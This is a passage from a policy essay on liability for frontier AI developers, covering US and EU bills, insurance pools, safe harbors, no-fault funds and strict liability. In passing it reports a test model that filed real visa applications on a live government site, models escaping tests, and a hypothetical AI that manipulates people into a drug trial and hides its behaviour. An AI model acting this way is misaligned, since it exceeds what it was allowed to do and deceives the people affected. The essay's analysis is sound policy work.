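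Under the draft, the department would have needed an order from a federal judge to stop a dangerous model. The judge would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

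Anthropic had asked for much stronger oversight in June. The California Assembly committee quotes an essay in which Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should block or reverse a release that failed high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have given independent evaluators access to its most capable models and let them publish their disagreements with the developer.

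Four months later, Anthropic's draft made a dangerous release much harder to block. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government failing to enforce them against everyone. That fear had some basis after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A company can reasonably want a judge to review such a decision, but the draft went further and denied the department any power to improve the standards.

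Hashim did think the draft had good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Proposals to increase developers' liability

Some members of Congress want developers to face more lawsuits. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm. The bill would make suing easier for third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help a company such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI.

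Trahan is also one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors. In 1957 and 1986, Congress reduced an industry's liability and relied on a regulator to keep it safe. Trahan has instead proposed increasing both regulation and liability. The two can work together, because the threat of a lawsuit would give a developer a reason to fix dangers that inspectors may miss.

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin call their product liability bill the AI LEAD Act, and Hawley's office compared AI systems to a defective toy car that injures a child. A later Senate draft, summarized by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to show that a better one was possible. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount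 from either.

That draft would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. It might cancel the clause in OpenAI's standard terms that limits what it owes a business customer to a year's fees. A hospital that paid $200,000 a year for a model and lost $5 million because of it could then seek the other $4.8 million from the developer.

The European Commission moved the other way in 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to prove that someone was at fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

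After the directive's withdrawal, victims can still sue developers under each member country's negligence law, and the EU's new product liability rules will cover software. But a business that suffers only financial loss generally cannot use the product rules, so it has to prove fault under national law without the help the directive would have given.

### Leniency for companies that report incidents

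The federal government has offered developers one concession, in exchange for information. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

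The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on October 9 by warning that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that it would not tolerate late notice. It did not specify the consequences. Days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process.

By mid-November the task force had changed its approach and advised federal agencies to explicitly limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, so that companies would voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Each agency would decide when and how to follow the advice. Officials at the closed meeting said that existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent, a software company that also publishes news, attributes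 its account to an administration official.

Regulatory liability means penalties from government agencies. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, an agency might waive the developer's fine, but the hospital could still sue for its losses. The proposal is therefore much closer to aviation's leniency for pilots who report mistakes than to the vaccine or nuclear shields.

Leniency of this kind may not be enough to make companies report serious incidents. Suppose an incident costs a victim $20 million, and the victim has only a 20 percent chance of tracing it to the developer. The developer's expected damages are $4 million if it stays silent, but it may owe the full $20 million if its report reaches the victim. Waiving a $1 million fine would not make up for the extra $16 million. Leniency should work better for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss to sue over. The government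 could also encourage reporting by keeping reports confidential, but victims would then find it harder to learn who had harmed them.

### Do the five conditions explain the record?

| Proposal | Protection for companies | What they must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Immunity unless misconduct is intentional | Get a private certificate | Became law in 2026 as a voluntary scheme |
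| RISE Act, June 2025 | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | Publish specifications | Not passed |
| Ohio HB 628, December 2025 | Presumption against liability | Pass an IVO's checks | In committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 | Immunity for catastrophes unless intentional or reckless | Publish a protocol and a report | Stalled in May 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Right to mention verification in private suits | Pass an IVO's checks | Signed |
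| White House task force, November 2026 | Limits on regulatory liability for 12 months | Report incidents | Advice to agencies |

The bills that offered developers the most protection have failed, stalled or had that protection removed. Developers' shortage of insurance and the lack of a credible worst-case estimate had little visible influence on the bills' terms. None set a dollar cap on liability, created a fund for victims or required insurance. The $1 billion figure in SB 3444 was the threshold at which protection began.

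The lack of a regulator mattered more. A California Senate committee objected to SB 813 partly because nobody would adequately supervise the certifiers, and critics of SB 3444 objected that Illinois would give up a lot and get little in return. Illinois also had no reason to fear a shortage of AI models. In its stated case for SB 3444, OpenAI did not warn that it would stop selling them if the bill failed.

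The proposals do not divide neatly by party. Republicans introduced the RISE Act and the Ohio bill, while Democrats introduced SB 813 and SB 3444. Hawley, a Republican, and Durbin and Trahan, both Democrats, want to expand liability. A Republican administration refused the shield. Its quarrel with Anthropic may have sharpened the refusal, since Trump had mocked Amodei on social media days before Bessent spoke.

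Public distrust explains the federal answer better than it explains what happened in the states. Bessent spoke after a summer in which AI models had escaped tests and employees of AI companies had warned of disaster. But California's legislators had weakened SB 813's shield more than a year earlier, and SB 3444 had stalled two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Legislators may already have distrusted the industry, but the summer's incidents cannot explain those decisions.

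The AI industry was also divided. Small-aircraft makers won a liability shield in 1994 after they and their main union supported a single request. AI companies have made several different requests, and when OpenAI backed a liability shield, its closest rival called the shield a get-out-of-jail-free card.

The simplest explanation for the states' decisions is that the bills were a bad trade. This is hard to separate from the absence of the five conditions, because lawmakers who don't fear losing the product have little reason to accept a bad trade. A better test would be a proposal that, unlike any of these bills, limited developers' liability in exchange for binding safety standards and guaranteed payment to victims.

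## Which proposed AI liability bargains fit the conditions that exist?

Scholars and research institutes have drafted plans that come closer to such a trade than any of these bills. Some would limit what developers owe, others would increase it, and one, modeled on nuclear law, would do both.

### Nuclear-style liability for the worst accidents

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes special rules for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Developers would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for these events and would have to carry insurance.

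Strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness. Trout, who now works for the insurance startup AIUC, argues that developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act more independently and customers understand less about them. A developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the losses.

Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer, even if a customer or a cloud company had contributed to the accident. Insurers would no longer risk paying for the same accident through several companies' policies, so they could commit more money to the developer's policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that exclusive liability normally determines only whom victims may sue. The developer could still recover money from a careless customer afterwards.

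Trout would cap liability because he expects insurance for unlimited liability to be unaffordable. He would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a cap that high would reduce their compensation only a little, and compulsory insurance would increase it. He mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which extra liability would probably lead developers to do less work rather than take more care.

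Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, objects that a cap like Price-Anderson's makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a frontier model safe, so developers need the full threat of liability to be careful. Trout answers that the threat is never full, because a company ignores damages it could not pay. If it had to insure against those damages, it would pay for the risk every year in premiums.

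That answer depends on the cap staying above the developer's assets. In 2024, $200 billion was far more than OpenAI or Anthropic could have paid. Anthropic now has about $250 billion available, so a $200 billion cap would spare it up to $50 billion in damages. Congress could instead tie the cap to each developer's assets, say at twice their value, but Anthropic's cap would then be $500 billion, far more than the $300 million of insurance OpenAI reportedly has.

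Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests finding more cover by requiring only the few largest developers to insure, and only against catastrophes, but with high limits. He would also bar them from using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Ideally the developers would insure one another through a mutual, so that each had a reason to insist on safety at the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. He expects that if a law instead required thousands of businesses to carry $100 million of cover, insurers would compete on price, wait to learn about the risk from claims, and do little to prevent accidents.

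Under negligence law, courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could instead keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Trout prefers strict liability partly because the insurer would have to pay for an accident however common the bad practice was.

Trout expects insurers to ask for annual premiums above 10 percent of the policy limit for risks this uncertain, compared with 0.3 to 3 percent for typical technology liability policies. At 10 percent, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. That is about 3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but it would be a much heavier burden for a developer that loses money.

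The plan needs a rough estimate of the worst case, though a cap based on assets would make sizing it easier. It also needs an authority to decide which events qualify and to check that developers are insured. It does not depend on thin margins or on a public need for any particular model.

### Private insurance, an industry pool and the government

A second plan divides the cost of a catastrophe into layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by AIUC and its co-authors, includes a diagram of such a scheme but labels the proportions illustrative. CSIS puts private cover at about $500 million and the industry pool above it in the low tens of billions, with the federal government covering losses beyond both.

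If the pool held $20 billion, the layers would pay as follows:

| Total loss | Private insurance | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $179.5 billion |

The first layer looks achievable, since OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover already. The second layer would work like the nuclear pool, but the owners of 95 reactors share that pool's costs, and very few companies build frontier models. If six developers split $20 billion equally, each would owe $3.3 billion, almost as much cash as OpenAI expects to use in a month. The developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt, leaving the other five to pay $4 billion each.

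In the third layer, the government would promise more than it does for reactors. Price-Anderson guarantees no money above the industry's share, so an exact copy would guarantee victims of the $200 billion disaster only $20.5 billion.

CSIS wants federal money to cover losses beyond the industry's own capital, not to replace that capital, and prefers this to the federal terrorism insurance program, which AIUC's report calls a straight subsidy. But the suggested figures no longer fit that principle. Anthropic could now draw on about $250 billion, enough to cover a $200 billion loss by itself. If the government covered everything above $20.5 billion, taxpayers would protect Anthropic's shareholders and lenders from most of a bill the company could have paid. Federal coverage should start only after the responsible developer has used up its own assets, or developers should pay for the guarantee.

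*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes such a charge, which developers would pay to the government for each large training run, based on its risk. The original nuclear fee, by contrast, depended only on a reactor's power, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. To estimate AI risks, the government would survey experts every year and pay a bonus for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If 40 percent of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 percent, but the group had expected only 25 percent to do so, those 40 percent would get the bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most others to answer honestly earns the most by being honest too.

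Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so officials could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. This is a clever way to get private knowledge out of companies, but nobody has tried it on rare disasters, and it would reward experts who share a blind spot for agreeing with one another. Some charge is still better than none, because a guarantee has a cost before anyone claims on it, although CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out. If the $200 billion loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the government's share has an expected cost of $179.5 million a year.

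### Why AI losses are harder to layer than reactor accidents

CSIS itself makes the strongest objection to copying the nuclear scheme. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, run by a small number of companies and supervised by one agency. An accident at one of them is a single event in a single place. Frontier models also come from a few developers, but one model may be part of millions of business processes at tens of thousands of organizations with no common regulator, so losses can appear almost anywhere.

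Kierans and colleagues nevertheless call nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because both could cause a catastrophe and both need liability rules in place before one happens. They are right about the possible size of the harm, but a layered scheme also depends on how the harm is distributed.

Suppose a faulty model update costs 20,000 businesses $500,000 each over several months, or $10 billion in all. If this counts legally as one event, private insurance pays $500 million and the pool pays $9.5 billion. If each business's loss counts as a separate event, none comes near $500 million and the pool pays nothing. Many of the businesses, unlike a reactor's neighbors, would also have signed contracts that limit their claims against the developer to a year's fees. A scheme that covered only what the developer legally owed would leave most of their losses unpaid.

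CSIS wants Congress to settle these questions in advance by defining which kinds of failure qualify, how large the total loss must be and which official decides. As a warning, it cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

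Congress could solve much of the problem with good drafting. The law could add up all losses from the same model defect over 12 months and specify whether the pool also protects the insurers of businesses that use AI. The losses would still be harder to find than a damaged reactor. CSIS therefore recommends collecting incident data first and authorizing the backstop last.

### A safe harbor for verified developers

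Dean Ball's plan needs no estimate of the worst case, because developers would earn protection by meeting a standard instead of paying up to a limit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to check developers' safety and security. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a heightened standard of care could not be sued when customers misused their models to harm others.

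Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone, but a power company can be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire. He also thinks lawsuits are an erratic way to set safety standards, because most cases settle without creating a precedent and juries can award very different sums for similar injuries.

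The safe harbor would be narrower than the complete defense in the first version of California's SB 813. Ball wrote in 2025 that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model under test escaped and began defrauding people. The safe harbor would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, because no customer had misused the models that broke in.

The comparison with electricity is weaker for misuse that a developer could have prevented. A power company cannot supply current that works in a hospital but not in a fraudster's computer. AI developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor accounts for abuse. Weil similarly argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are trying to build safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones. If a certificate removed liability for misuse, developers would have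 less reason to improve those safeguards beyond what the certificate required.

Weil's main objection to verification is that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. CSIS replies that states would license verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers would still examine developers carefully because their own money would be at risk. Fathom, the group that developed the verifier idea, funded the CSIS report. Licensing and the share ban would not remove a verifier's fear of losing its fees. The point about insurers holds only if the developer remains liable, because an insurer has no reason to question a certificate that blocks a $2 billion claim.

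AIUC's report warns against trading blanket immunity for certification in this way, calling it a cruder substitute for liability insurance. AIUC would lose business if certificates replaced insurance, but its argument is sound. A verifier that approves a dangerous developer may lose only a client, whereas an insurer that sold the developer a $500 million policy could lose the full amount. Under Connecticut's weaker rule, the insurer still has money at stake.

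A safe harbor therefore needs a regulator strong enough to stop verifiers from becoming lenient, and it must offer developers something they want. If victims already struggle to prove negligence, immunity from negligence claims is worth little, and few developers will accept a demanding inspection to get it. The immunity would be more attractive if the law first made developers strictly liable.

### A no-fault fund on the vaccine model

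Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money spent on injury lawsuits, compared with about 85 percent of the money spent through the vaccine program. If those figures held for AI, victims would receive about $35 million more for every $100 million spent through a fund instead of the courts.

An AI fund could collect a small fee each time someone used a covered product, and pay injured people without requiring proof of carelessness. Officials would need a list of recognized injuries, like the Vaccine Injury Table, and some way to tell whether AI had caused them. That might be possible for a hospital tool that recommends drug doses, since the hospital would have a record of the recommendation, the dose and the patient's reaction. It would be much harder for a general chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot about a headache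 and then delays seeing a doctor, the harm could come from the chatbot's answer, the patient's decision or the disease.

Trout makes the most serious objection. He argues that a national fund financed by a flat charge, such as the per-barrel oil tax that pays for spills, weakens the incentive to be careful more than any other kind of insurance does. Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 500 million questions a year. One causes 100 serious injuries and the other causes 400, at an average cost of $400,000 per injury. The fund needs $200 million, or 20 cents a question, so each developer pays $100 million. The safer developer pays $60 million more than the cost of the harm it caused, and the more dangerous one pays $60 million less.

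Officials could instead charge by risk, as Congress first did for vaccines, with a fee of 8 cents a question for the safer chatbot and 32 cents for the more dangerous one. But risk-based fees require reliable injury rates, and a developer may replace a model before officials have counted the injuries it caused. Trout considers a flat-rate fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation, which frontier models lack, unlike childhood vaccines.

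Tran's doubts about whether AI is a public good also weaken the case for putting taxpayers' money into a fund. A fund paid for entirely by developers would avoid that problem, but it would still leave out many victims if it covered only Americans. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. A patient there might have a claim against the local company but no access to an American fund.

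A fund would suit frequent, modest injuries from a few well-defined products, but it would be a poor fit for a rare catastrophe, because one payout could use up years of small fees.

### Strict liability without a bargain

Weil would give developers no liability shield. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers would be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. He argues that courts in negligence cases consider whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court may consider whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

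Strict liability would make the developer consider that second question. If a model brings in $10 billion and causes $1 billion of harm, the developer can release it and pay for the harm. If the expected harm is $12 billion, the developer has a reason to wait. Weil accepts that this does not work for disasters that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts, so he would add punitive damages for near misses.

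In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries, plus an amount reflecting the risk that a similar but more capable system might have hidden its behavior until it could do far more damage.

That extra payment depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. For a $10 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 near misses, courts could charge $10 billion for each near miss. With ten, they would have to charge $1 trillion each, which no developer could pay. Weil concedes that if near misses are that rare, the government may have to approve models before release, as it does drugs.

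Trout raises four objections to these damages: they might violate the constitutional right to due process, suitable near misses might be hard to find, courts' estimates of the risks would vary wildly, and developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. The constitutional objection is serious because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If the drug trial's victims received $5 million, a $10 billion penalty would be 2,000 times as much. Weil calls for research to help courts estimate the risks, which would make awards less erratic but would not remove the constitutional limit.

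Weil's case for strict liability does not depend on these damages, and a model bill published in July 2026 adopts strict liability without them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Losses within a 12-month period could be added together, which would help with failures spread across many businesses.

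The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are powerful enough to cause such harm. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the amount according to their part in causing the harm. For five years after release, developers of open-weight models would remain responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model. The bill would also cancel contracts that made customers cover a frontier developer's liability.

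The thresholds in the Institute's bill are close to those in Illinois's SB 3444 but have the opposite effect. Once an accident had killed 100 people, the Illinois bill would have ended a careless developer's liability, whereas the Institute's bill would free every victim's family from having to prove carelessness. Both bills draw an arbitrary line. If an accident killed 99 people, their families would still have to win ordinary negligence or product liability cases.

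The larger weakness is that the provisions the Future of Life Institute lists do not include compulsory insurance, so a small developer could still leave most victims unpaid. Adding Trout's insurance requirement would help victims without shielding developers from liability.

Strict liability could also tempt developers to move abroad, though they would still be liable for injuries in the United States. To help victims collect from a developer with no assets in their country, Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

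### Which designs need an exit threat?

Congress can impose a duty on developers whether or not they threaten to leave, but it needs a stronger reason to give up victims' claims or promise public money. Most of these plans combine duties with concessions, so the two need to be assessed separately.

| Design | Parts Congress could impose | Parts that need an exit threat or another good reason |
|---|---|---|
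| Trout's nuclear-style plan | Strict liability and compulsory insurance | A cap below what the developer could pay |
| Layered scheme | Private cover and the industry pool | A free or underpriced government guarantee |
| Safe harbor | Verification | Immunity for customers' misuse |
| No-fault fund | Developers' fees and payments to victims | Ending the right to sue |
| Strict liability | All of it | None |

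The developer in the earlier exit example was $13 billion a year better off staying than closing, so closing would make sense only if new duties cost it more than that. Two billion dollars in insurance premiums would be far too little. A smaller developer might leave at a lower cost, but Congress could exempt it or subsidize its insurance without protecting the largest companies.

The government could also guarantee payment to victims without protecting the developer. After a $200 billion disaster, it could pay victims promptly and then recover as much as possible from the developer. Congress did something similar for the swine flu vaccine in 1976. Taxpayers would still cover whatever the developer could not pay, but the developer would have as much to lose as before.

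A concession to developers might still help pass a law they would otherwise block. The one that would cost victims least is probably a liability cap set above the developer's combined assets and insurance coverage. Victims would lose almost nothing, and insurers and the industry pool would have a definite limit to plan for.
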